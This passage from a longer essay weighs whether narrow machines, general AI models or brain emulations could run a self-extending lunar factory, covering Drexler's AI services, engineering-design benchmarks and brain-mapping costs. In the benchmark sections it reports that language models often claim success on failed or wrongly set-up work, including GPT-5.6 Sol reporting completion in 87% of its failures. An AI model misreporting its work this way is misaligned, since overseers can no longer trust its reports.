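### A factory that keeps its supervisors

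Some designers still rely on people. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, suggests that a fully self-copying factory may require technology far beyond what we can now imagine. He instead proposes a "guided" factory that would generate its own power and use local material to make almost all the parts it needs to grow, but would get most of its complicated machinery from Earth.

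On the Moon, people would probably run the factory from many computers on Earth. On Mercury, Mars or an asteroid, astronauts would run it on site, which avoids the long radio delay. Shubov counts a doubling whenever the factory's mass, power supply and output of machines have all doubled, even if it hasn't produced an exact copy of itself. He thinks it may take hundreds of thousands of expert-years just to design the part of the factory that shapes and assembles components.

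Engineers on hand could deal with unfamiliar faults and change the factory's methods for new ground. The plan therefore avoids the hardest part of the argument for general intelligence by including people who have it. But Shubov expects the crew to grow along with the factory, which makes the plan difficult.

Shubov thinks a factory that doubles in less than a year could become a large colony within two decades. If its crew doubled each time, ten astronauts would become ten million people after twenty doublings, and nearly all of them would have to travel from Earth. After thirty doublings there would be almost 11 billion, more than the number of people now alive, and Shubov's full plan needs about fifty doublings. Human populations rarely double in less than twenty years, so a crewed factory would have to slow down or need fewer people per machine as it grew. Copied brains could remove this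 limit if anyone could make them.

### Which claims the engineering replies support

Each way of coping with unforeseen faults supports some of the claims about narrow machines better than others.

| Reply | Supervised operation | Unattended operation | Self-extending operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the environment | Reduces calls for help | Works while conditions stay within the expected range | Avoids new conditions instead of adapting to them |
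| Standardise and carry spares | Makes repairs quicker | Works until spares run out or a shared fault stops everything | Supplies only existing designs |
| Discard and replace | Saves diagnosis | Can work for years if the plant makes its own replacements | Repeats any mistake in the design |
| Stop safely | Gives people time to respond | Works if the machine can restart or another can take over | Provides no new method |
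| Ask people | Works while there are enough helpers | Unavailable by definition | Works only because people do the redesign |

The case for supervised operation is strong, at least until the number of machines grows much faster than the rate of interventions per machine falls. Unattended operation is plausible for a plant that stays on familiar ground, makes its own spares and can keep working after losing machines. But if a crust like the one on Mars stopped every kind of digger the plant could make, the plant would need a new design, and none of these replies includes a way to produce one.

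## Can a collection of narrow systems do an engineer's job?

A human engineer would use general intelligence to design a digger for ground that stops all the existing ones, because the problem is new. But much of an engineer's work is smaller jobs, such as sketching options, calculating forces and comparing test results, and programs already do some of these. If separate programs could do all of them, a plant might redesign its machines without anything like an artificial engineer. Eric Drexler has made a similar argument.

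### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), writing mainly about safety in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to imagining advanced AI as a single artificial mind with its own goals. He saw that people developed AI systems for particular tasks, such as translating text, and expected this to continue as the systems improved. He called these tasks services, meaning work that somebody wants done, using limited time and resources.

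A fixed set of services would fail at anything its developers had not foreseen. Drexler's solution is that AI systems could also develop new services, because research and development consists of tasks too. If a plant needs a calculation that none of its programs can do, a development service writes one that can. Drexler calls the whole collection "comprehensive AI services".

Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. In a 2018 talk with the same title, he said that we call a child intelligent for being able to learn, but an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to learn could still solve them. Machine learning often separates the two, since developers train a system and then put the finished version to work. The programs running a plant could therefore have fixed skills while the learning happened somewhere else.

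### Designing a drill head

Drexler uses engineering design as one of his main examples. Suppose a drill on the Moon stalls in a hard layer 20 centimetres down. The rig has a mass of 300 kilograms, so in lunar gravity it can press down with at most about 490 newtons. The drill head has six cutters, each with a contact area of four square millimetres. If the layer breaks at 30 newtons per square millimetre, each cutter needs 120 newtons and the head needs 720, which is more than the rig can apply.

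In a system like Drexler's, the redesign would pass through several services.

| Service | What it does for the drill |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Receives the complaint and asks what the hole is for |
| Specification | Writes the requirements: cut the layer with under 400 newtons, fit the existing shaft, use steel the plant can make, last for 50 metres |
| Generation | Proposes heads with three cutters, or six sharper ones |
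| Simulation | Calculates the force, wear and heat for each head |
| Comparison | Rejects heads that miss a requirement and ranks the rest |
| Library | Stores successful designs for later projects |
| Field records | Track how long the new head lasts |

A head with three cutters needs 360 newtons, and so does one with six sharper cutters that each touch half as much ground. Each of the three cutters wears faster because it removes twice as much material, while the sharper cutters break more easily. A program can weigh these disadvantages once the requirements include how long the head must last.

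Drexler points out that people organise design work in much the same way. A single artificial mind would have to do the same jobs internally, and "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." He expects real services to be more specialised than these, because designing a chip takes different methods from designing an aircraft's structure. In a similar discussion of medical research, he says AI systems could also take over project management and resource allocation.

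Suppose the specification is wrong about why the drill stalls. The layer contains ice, which turns to vapour as the drill warms it and then freezes again around the shaft. Both new heads meet every requirement but still jam. Fixing the drill requires a system that can question the specification, identify ice as a possible cause, and devise a test, such as drilling slowly with long pauses so that the head stays cold. None of the services in the table has the job of checking whether the specification is right. A development service could add ice to the simulator, but only after something else had identified the problem.

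### The service that understands the problem

In a 2022 piece about how to control powerful AI, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares made a similar objection in an imagined conversation with Drexler. He expected developers who split AI into services to "either fail to capture the heart of intelligence" or put so much general intelligence into one service that the original safety problem would return there. He warned that he might be misrepresenting the people he was answering.

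His objection also applies to machine design. Whichever service identifies ice as a possible cause of the jams has to combine information about drills, heat and frozen soil in a way that nobody wrote down beforehand. The plant will keep making drill heads that jam unless some service can do this, and a service that can is doing the part of the engineer's job that seemed to need general intelligence.

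Drexler has a good reply to the safety version of the objection, because his model doesn't require services to be weak or ignorant. In his talk, he imagines a translation system that knows chemistry, history and human motives because this improves its translations, but that only turns one text into another. A diagnostic service could likewise know all of engineering and only list possible causes for a stalled drill. It would not need control of the drill or any long-term goals.

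This reply doesn't show that narrow systems are enough, because nobody could specify in advance the range of problems such a diagnostic service would have to handle. Drexler's subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, itself presents the services as general intelligence. He makes a good case that no single mind has to be in charge, but the collection he describes is generally intelligent as a whole, and some of its services may be too.

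### How finely the work divides

Robin Hanson, the economist whose upload model prompted the 2013 exchange, compares AI services to firms in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. A firm tends to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, it usually does better to buy from a specialist. Hanson says most scholars today don't expect even unregulated firms to become as large as Marx and Engels predicted. Marx and Engels thought one monopolist would dominate each industry and that these monopolists would then merge into a few giant firms. He thinks people make a similar mistake when they expect one huge AI system to do everything.

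Hanson quotes critics who disagree. AI researcher Rohin Shah argues that in computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task beat systems that people had split into stages. He expects comprehensive services to arrive first, but he thinks a unified system will do better at most tasks once somebody can build one. Another critic argues that many complex tasks are hard to divide, and that services needing similar abilities would be more efficient as one system. Hanson replies that even the best current systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider scope will need more.

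Parts of the drill project fit Hanson's view well. The program that designs the head can order steel by grade without information about how the furnace works. The number of cutters, their shape and the drilling speed are harder to divide between services, because changing one changes the best choice for the others. Diagnosis is harder still to divide, because choosing which specialist to ask requires some idea of the cause.

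More than four years after Drexler's report, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued that it had neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on a wide range of data and then adapt to many tasks. In his example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so automating 1,000 tasks costs $1,000 trillion. But if a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, while all 1,000 cost only about $2 trillion. Automation would then arrive in a large jump, not task by task as Hanson predicted.

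Barnett still expects specialised systems, because a smaller model adapted to one task is cheaper to run. The robot models that need extra training for each factory job already follow this pattern. A lunar plant could therefore use only narrow programs day to day and still depend on a general model to produce new ones.

### Narrow design programs and independent checks

Some narrow programs have produced designs that engineers would have been unlikely to think of. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas designed by an evolutionary program. The program started with randomly bent wires, simulated how each would transmit, kept the best and varied them. The results looked like mangled paper clips. When the planned orbit changed, people had to notice that the program's targets were out of date, but once engineers gave it new ones, they had a new antenna within about a month.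 Flying the antennas tested them far better than another simulation would have.

Generative design software works in a similar way on structural parts. An engineer marks the loads, the fixed points and the space available, and the program removes material where the simulated stress is low. If the engineer marks the wrong loads, the program will still produce a good part for those loads.

Google's chip-layout program, AlphaChip, is more controversial. It arranges the large blocks of a chip one at a time and learns from a score for the finished arrangement. In 2021 Google researchers reported that it produced layouts at least as good as human experts' in less than six hours, and the company has used its layouts in its own AI chips. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that the program learns inefficiently from its attempts, and that a good layout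 depends on many factors, including wire length and power delivery.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested Google's method against other layout programs, including a stronger version of an older search method. They made new public test chips and measured the finished layouts with commercial software. They concluded that important confirming evidence was still missing, including evidence on how well the method scales. Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts shows that a narrow program can do this job, but not that it does the job better than older narrow programs.

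Simulation surrogates, which are neural networks trained on the results of a slow simulation to predict new results quickly, need similar caution. In 2024 Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve fluid-flow equations better than standard methods, and found that 60 had compared their method with a weak alternative. A surrogate trained only on data from dry soil will also predict a drilling force for icy soil, without any warning that predictions outside its training range may be unreliable.

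### What general-purpose models can design

General-purpose language models have begun to compete with narrow design software. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. Expanding the stent with a balloon strains the bends in its struts. The computer model of the stent has about 1,650 adjustable values, and each simulation takes about two hours. GPT-6 Astra could run 15 simulations, including one of the original design.

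GPT-6 Astra read the results, wrote its own programs to analyse them, and submitted up to three new designs at a time. It reduced the main measure of strain by 32%, for $19 in model fees. Tosca, a narrow program that engineers use to refine shapes, improved the original design by about a tenth with the same number of simulations and then made no further progress. Starostina and colleagues also checked an earlier GPT-6 Astra design in a more detailed simulation that the model had never seen. The design reduced strain by 25% in the original simulation and by 14% in the more detailed one.

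The researchers shuffled the strain figures between bends to test whether GPT-6 Astra was using them or relying on prior knowledge. The model then stopped directing its changes at the bends that were actually under the most strain, so it must have been using the figures.

Narrow programs were still useful. A good conventional optimiser was competitive on a simpler problem with only four adjustable values. Tosca also worked well when it started from a stent that GPT-6 Astra had redesigned. This suggests using the general model to find a new concept and the narrow program to refine it.

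However, people still had to set up the simulation, because weaker language models accept incorrect set-ups and report success. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) measured how often language models make such mistakes when they write the simulations. Averaged over the eight best models with publicly available weights, 9.9% of tasks produced no simulation that ran, and 17.1% produced one that ran but contained hard-to-detect physical errors, so nearly one in five of the simulations that ran was wrong. If a project needs five and the errors are independent, all five will be right only about 35% of the time.

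The best proprietary model in that test was much more reliable. On the easier tasks, it made about as many mistakes as it found in the human experts' instructions and solutions.

### Mechanisms that have to work

Unlike a stent, a mechanism has moving parts that must work together. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 46 mechanisms to design, including clamps, locks and alarm clocks. A design succeeded if it did everything required in simulation and its parts didn't run into each other. Between them, the models solved 34 of the 46, but the best model solved only five of the 15 hardest. All four did worst on mechanisms that depended heavily on contact and friction, which are also difficult for robots.

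The amount of help the models received from the testing software made a large difference.

| Help with testing | GPT-6 Astra, out of 46 | Grok 4.6, out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Full tests that report only pass or fail | 0 | 8 |
| Full tests that report what went wrong | 22 | 19 |

GPT-6 Astra got zero partly because it submitted unfinished designs. The improvement from 8 to 22 shows how much good tests matter. With only a simulator, GPT-6 Astra tested an alarm clock's timekeeping and striker separately, but never set the alarm and let it go off. In the finished clock, the hour wheel collided with the alarm lever.

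Full tests also revealed faults that a short trial missed. A gripper designed by Claude Fable 5.1 worked once but left the object tilted, so its second grasp missed. The model widened the pads and the support and reduced the force. The second grasp then held with 14.4 newtons, above the required 10. A general model repaired its own design without human advice, but it relied on a test that specified repeated use. For a machine that nobody has built before, a person or a system would also have to work out which tests to run.

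Passing a strength test doesn't guarantee an efficient part either. In *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026), language models designed parts that had to bear between two and five times the expected load. The approved designs could bear close to five times the load, so they probably used more material than necessary. A growing plant could tolerate this in a drill head, but overbuilding every machine would waste metal and slow the plant's growth.

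### From a design to a finished part

Engineers usually pass their work between several programs, just as Drexler's services would pass work to each other. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. When a task required several programs in a set order, only 6 of 168 attempts succeeded. Some of the failures happened at the handoffs, such as when a drawing lost its scale because another program imported it incorrectly.

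All 28 attempts at the original versions of four of the tasks failed, but 13 of 28 succeeded in a second version that let the models choose their own software and route. Gao and colleagues blame the handoffs. Easier marking may explain part of the difference, because they checked only the final design in the second version. Even so, the result fits Shah's expectation that dividing a job can make it harder. Engineers could reduce the losses from handoffs by agreeing on standard file formats and checking every transfer.

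The models did worst at preparing instructions for the machines that cut parts, where none scored above 12.5. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) says that language models cannot write blueprints with the accuracy engineers need. This accuracy matters because a part like the drill's shaft won't fit if the hole is slightly too small.

Gao and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, and results go out of date quickly. McCarthy and Perrett (2026), at the software company Autodesk, found that the best model in their test, GPT-5.2, was far behind professional designers at editing three-dimensional designs. They also found that automatic scores did not correlate strongly with experts' ratings, so a model could improve its score without becoming correspondingly more useful to a designer.

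Laboratory work has similar problems with checking results. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, partly because its software had misinterpreted the X-ray measurements. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more useful result with a general-purpose model. GPT-5 designed over 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory and reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%. People still prepared the chemicals and helped improve the procedures.

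### A general designer with narrow machines

These results change the argument about narrow machines. In 2013 the alternatives seemed to be programs with fixed skills or copied human brains. As of late 2026, general-purpose models can do a good deal of an engineer's desk work, though they need good tests and make mistakes that are hard to see. They are much less reliable at controlling robot hands. A likely arrangement is therefore for a general model to design machines and diagnose faults while narrow machines dig, carry and assemble.

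In the drill example, the general model would identify the ice as a possible cause of the problem and plan the test. A narrow drilling system would run the test, a conventional optimiser would refine the design of the new drill head, and a robot would fit it. Ordinary simulators and planners could also catch some of the general model's mistakes.

This arrangement would easily satisfy the claim about supervised operation, because people would still check the designs and handle whatever the model couldn't. It could also reduce the number of people needed. In the earlier example of 1,000 machines with faults that each took 100 hours to resolve, the fleet needed 19 people on shift. If a general model did 90% of that work, two people would be enough.

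A plant could also run unattended if a general model on site replaced the people on call. But this would not show that narrow machines are enough, because a system with general intelligence would be handling the exceptions. The plant would need enough computing power to run the model, and it could add copies to supervise more machines only as fast as it obtained more chips.

Unnoticed mistakes would also matter more without people. In Gao and colleagues' tests, 87% of the failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended with the model reporting that it had finished. A human engineer might catch an error before anyone made the part, but an unattended plant could copy it into every new machine. It would be safer to build one machine to a new design, run it for a few weeks and compare it with the old type.

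In self-extending operation, a general model could supply the redesign ability that a set of narrow machines lacks, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the stent experiment, people chose the goal, wrote the simulation and decided which dimensions could change. To fix the jammed drill, a model would have to discover that its simulation was missing something, arrange a measurement, correct the simulation, and get a new head made and tested in the same ground. None of these mechanical-design tests required a model to do all of that.

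## How hard is whole brain emulation?

In 2013, Armstrong called copies of human engineers the safe choice because human engineers can already solve problems such as why a drill has jammed. This depends on being able to copy a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. Nobody has made a faithful copy of any animal's brain, even that of a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers can map the wiring of small brains and run crude models of large ones, but they know much less about how brains change during learning.

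### Maps, simulations and emulations

A wiring map, or connectome, records a brain's neurons and the synapses where they connect. It doesn't compute anything. To get a working model, researchers add equations for what each neuron does with its input. A common one treats a neuron as a leaky store of charge:

τ dV/dt = RI − V

Here V is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, I is the current from its synapses, R is its electrical resistance and τ is the time over which charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back to zero.

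Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 7 millivolts, and a steady input would eventually raise the voltage to 10 millivolts. The neuron then fires about 40 times a second. If its synapses were a fifth weaker, it would fire about 24 times a second, and if they were a third weaker, it would never fire. A wiring map shows how many synapses two neurons share but not how strong they are, so researchers have to measure or guess the strengths.

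The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style. If asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

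Models also differ in whether their connections change. In a living brain, synapses get stronger or weaker with use, and neurons form new synapses and lose old ones. A model with fixed connections can respond to sensory input, but it can't store lasting memories.

### From a brain to a working model

Scanning starts with a dead brain, which technicians preserve with chemicals, stain with heavy metals and cut into sections tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope then photographs the sections one by one. In expansion microscopy, technicians instead soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly, often to between 4 and 20 times its original width. Synapses are then visible under an ordinary light microscope, and coloured labels show which proteins they contain, which electron microscopy reveals little about.

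Software then follows each neuron's branches from image to image. A branch one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. Even if the software averages one random mistake per 50,000 images, it will trace only 37% of such branches correctly. People therefore proofread the results, looking for places where the software has cut a neuron in two or joined two neurons.

Preserved tissue has no activity, so researchers must study living brains to learn how neurons compute. They insert electrodes or genetically alter neurons to glow when active. They can also switch neurons on with light and see which others respond. They adjust the model until its activity matches the recordings. Finally, they give the model a simulated or robotic body, so that its movements affect what it senses next.

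Nobody has recorded even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and about 80% of the brain of a young zebrafish, which has around 100,000 neurons. The zebrafish recordings usually take about one picture a second, but some of the fish's neurons fire 40 times a second.

In mice, researchers have recorded the activity of up to a million neurons, a little over 1% of the brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't pick out single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. For large brains, researchers will probably have to infer what neurons do from their shape, connections and chemistry, and nobody has yet shown that this works for a whole brain.

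### The worm

Researchers published the worm's first wiring map in 1986 and have made about ten more since. An ordinary home computer can run a model of the worm's nervous system. The worm should be the easiest of these animals to emulate, but its wiring map turned out to predict poorly where signals go.

In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took different routes from those the map predicts, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no synapse with. The worm has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, one family of these chemicals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them.

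BAAIWorm, a model released in 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Its developers could check only five of the neurons against electrical measurements, and estimated the rest by grouping similar neurons. Real worms also sleep, search for lost food and learn to avoid smells they associate with harm.

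Simeon and colleagues instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for at most about 20 seconds. If accuracy keeps improving with more data at the same rate, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because the network's internal parts don't correspond to the worm's.

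Critics of brain emulation often point to this lack of success. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, replies that the worm is harder to study than its size suggests, because it twists so much as it crawls that software loses track of its neurons. This is a fair reason to look at other small animals too, but researchers have recorded only half of a worm's neurons even when they hold it still.

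### The virtual fly

In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years.

Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, turned this map into a working model the same year. Every neuron follows a leaky equation like the one above, with the same threshold and leak time. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single figure for the whole brain. The researchers chose that figure so that activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons would make the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

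The researchers then used the model to predict which other neurons would respond and what would happen if they switched particular neurons on or off. Experiments on real flies confirmed 91% of 164 predictions. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and good evidence that wiring explains a lot about these circuits. But the predictions cover only feeding and cleaning the antennae. The model's neurons also stay inactive until stimulated, whereas many neurons in a living fly are active all the time.

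In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and feeds. The company called the fly an upload. *Муха на экране* ("The fly on the screen"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, explains that Eon combined several published models, including the Berkeley one. Shiu is now Eon's chief engineer. Eon's own contribution was to connect the brain to the body in a loop, so that the fly's movements change what it senses.

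| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections between neurons in the brain | Measured in one fly |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Predicted from microscope images by software |
| Strength of each connection | Number of synapses times one fitted figure |
| Thresholds and leak times | The same values for every neuron |
| Vision | A separate model of the fly's visual system |
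| Body | A published mechanical model of a fly |
| Link from neurons to leg joints | Designed by engineers and partly trained |

The link to the joints is the least certain part, because a trained link can produce realistic walking from the wrong brain. Researchers at the University of Washington showed this with a hybrid they called a digital sphinx. They connected a worm's wiring map to a virtual fly's body through a small network they had trained to reproduce a real fly's walk. Although worms have no legs, the virtual fly walked convincingly.

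Eon's fly may depend on its wiring much more than the sphinx did, but a video can't show this. To find out, someone would have to silence neurons in the model and compare its behaviour with that of real flies. By mid-October 2026, Eon had not published a peer-reviewed description of the combined system. In March, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had not released the connection between brain and body, and that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

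A newer map may help with the missing link. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026 that researchers had published a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons. The 2024 map covers only the brain, but this one also includes the nerve cord, which contains the neurons that drive the legs.

### Mouse and human brains

Nobody has a wiring map of a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece reconstructed in detail is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, and people have proofread only a small fraction of them. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of a human brain. When researchers released its reconstruction in 2024, they had proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

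Researchers have run brain models of mouse and human size by filling in the wiring from statistics. In November 2025, a team from Japan and the United States reported running a model of a mouse's entire cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it represents each neuron's branches as well as its cell body. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. This is good evidence that computers can handle that much detail, but the model's wiring doesn't match that of any real mouse.

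The largest model has much simpler neurons. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion of them on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, taking roughly ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain time. An engineer thinking at that speed would need five days to do an hour's work.

The Fudan researchers based the wiring on an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI can't show individual neurons, so they had to guess which ones connect. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. The model has as many neurons as a human brain, but there is no reason to expect it to think like the author.

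### What a wiring map would cost

Estimates of the cost and time needed to map a mouse brain have fallen sharply. According to Schons, the research charity Wellcome estimated in 2023 that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. The whole project might take 17 years. Schons now thinks a map is possible in about five years for $100 million.

He relies on three advances. Expansion microscopy lets researchers use cheaper microscopes. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. The non-profit E11 Bio has developed protein "barcodes", which label each neuron with its own mixture of proteins so that software can recognise it again after a gap in the images. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give 262,144 possible combinations. Many of a mouse's neurons would share a combination, but rarely with a neighbour.

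The $100 million figure looks optimistic. An 80-fold reduction would bring Wellcome's proofreading estimate down to $90–260 million, before any imaging costs. Barcodes might provide the remaining savings, but nobody has used them on a whole brain. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons estimates the cost of the first mouse map in the "low hundreds of millions". He also puts current proofreading at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would come to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. The estimates vary so widely mainly because nobody knows how much of the work people will still have to do.

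Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one in the same time would require 48,000 of these microscopes. At $0.5–10 million each, they would cost $24–480 billion.

Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. One method, LICONN, has imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace neurons. At that speed, one microscope would take about 890,000 years to image a human brain. Another system, ExA-SPIM, records about 56 times as many points per second, but at a much coarser resolution.

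Nobody has combined that speed with LICONN's detail. If engineers could, the job would take about 16,000 microscope-years. Microscopes like these cost $175,000–250,000 each, so the microscopes for a one-year scan would cost $3–4 billion. Extra rounds of staining to identify more proteins would multiply the time.

Proofreading would be impossible without much better software. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 years for a million people working full time. That estimate is probably too low, because most of a neuron's branches extend beyond such a small sample.

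The images would take up 2–2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. Compression could shrink them by a factor of up to 128, to about 20 million drives. Schons estimates that the first map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, assuming software does nearly all the proofreading.

### What it would take to run a human brain

Running an emulation looks easier than making one. Schons estimates that emulating a mouse brain with very simple neurons would take about 20 GPUs, and a human brain about 20,000. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, running one emulated person would cost about $40,000 an hour.

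Memory is a bigger obstacle than calculation. A model of a human brain would need 1–3 petabytes, mostly for synapses. An advanced GPU holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take about 3,500 to 10,400 GPUs. These GPUs would also have to keep exchanging signals as neurons fire. The Fudan model ran so slowly mainly because its processors spent much of their time waiting for data from one another.

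The estimates for calculation are less consistent. For a mouse, Schons estimates 5–10 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second), while the 2025 report gives about 0.1 petaflops. Because the two agree on memory, the gap in calculation matters less than it seems, unless faithful emulation turns out to need more detailed models of neurons.

That could easily happen. Researchers don't know whether a model can leave out the branches of neurons, the cells that support them or most of the brain's chemistry. If each neuron needed ten times as much memory, running an emulated person would cost about $400,000 an hour at the same prices.

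### Why learning may be the hardest part

All these estimates assume that researchers know what to put in the model, but researchers mostly don't know how to model learning. An emulation needs rules for how its synapses change, and a scan shows only where the synapses were when the brain died.

Neuroscientists have measured simple versions of such rules. When one neuron fires just before another, the synapse between them often gets stronger by roughly

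Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δt is the time between the two firings, A is the largest possible change and τ sets how close together they must be. If the second neuron fires first, the synapse often gets weaker. With A at 1% and τ at 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by 0.6%.

In a living brain, how a synapse changes depends partly on the type of neuron and on chemicals such as dopamine. The neuroscientist Eve Marder showed that such chemicals can make the same small network of lobster neurons produce quite different patterns of activity. Changes in the brain also happen at very different speeds. Some synapses change within minutes, while neurons take days or weeks to grow new branches.

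To discover these rules, researchers would ideally watch the same synapses for weeks in an active brain. But the methods that show every synapse destroy the brain, and recordings of living brains cover only part of the activity for minutes or hours at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues think the rules may matter as much as the wiring, but that researchers still mostly can't track these changes reliably.

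Mistakes in learning rules also build up. In a model with fixed connections, a synapse that starts 1% too strong stays that way, but if a faulty rule strengthens it by an extra 1% every day, it will be nearly 38 times too strong after a year. Real brains have ways of keeping their activity stable, and an emulation would have to reproduce those too. An emulation might behave normally in a short test and still go badly wrong after months of work.

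Keeping the connections fixed would avoid the problem but remove much of what makes a copied engineer useful. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hold a conversation, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of events. He could still learn some physical skills, which a model with fixed connections couldn't. An engineer copied this way might suggest a sensible repair for a digger but wouldn't remember the next day that the repair had failed.

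### How soon it could happen

There is a reasonable case for optimism. Mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Researchers can record about 100 times as much data per second from living neurons as they could in 2008. Preserved brains don't change, so researchers can take longer to scan them or use more machines, and no known physical limit prevents this. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could make a large difference.

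Researchers may also be able to do without some measurements. Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of part of the fly's visual system from its wiring and trained it to detect motion. According to Троицкий вариант, the model's predictions of neural activity agreed with about 25 independent studies, although the researchers had not tuned it to those recordings. If wiring and training on a task can often replace recordings, the limits on recording large brains will matter much less.

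The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. Schons guesses that, if emulating a small animal succeeds first, a convincing mouse emulation will follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that either could easily cost ten times as much, and that the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer.

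These forecasts come from people who work in the field, and past progress suggests later dates. The largest complete brain map grew from a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 to 139,255 neurons in 2024. At the same average rate, researchers would map a mouse brain in the early 2060s and a human brain a little after 2100. That may be too pessimistic, because automatic tracing has improved a lot recently. But a map is only the first part of an emulation, and researchers have had the worm's map for 40 years without fully emulating its brain.

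Schons expects AI to speed up some steps greatly but doubts that it will speed up the whole process as much. Chemicals take time to soak into tissue, and animals take time to grow and learn. Researchers would also have to test an emulation's long-term memory over a long period, at least until they could run it faster than a living brain.

He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. These emulations wouldn't have any particular engineer's memories or training, so they would have to learn engineering, which would require learning rules that nobody yet knows.

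## Would emulated people make the physical work easier to automate?

If researchers worked out how brains learn and produced emulated people who could study engineering, a lunar plant could have engineers who need no food, air or trip home. Creating those engineers is probably harder than building narrow machines for the routine work, and they would still need the machines.

### Comparing the two routes

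| | Narrow automation | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | Mostly engineering, such as dexterity, durability and making parts locally | Basic science, such as how synapses change and which details matter |
| Partial success | Each machine saves labour once it works | Useful to scientists, but supplies no worker |
| Checking progress | Count output, failures and calls for help | No agreed tests, and few recordings of large brains |
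| Cost of a first result | Small for one machine, perhaps tens of billions of dollars for a whole plant | Tens of billions of dollars, very uncertain |
| Cost of one more worker | A robot and its controller | A robot and about 20,000 processors |

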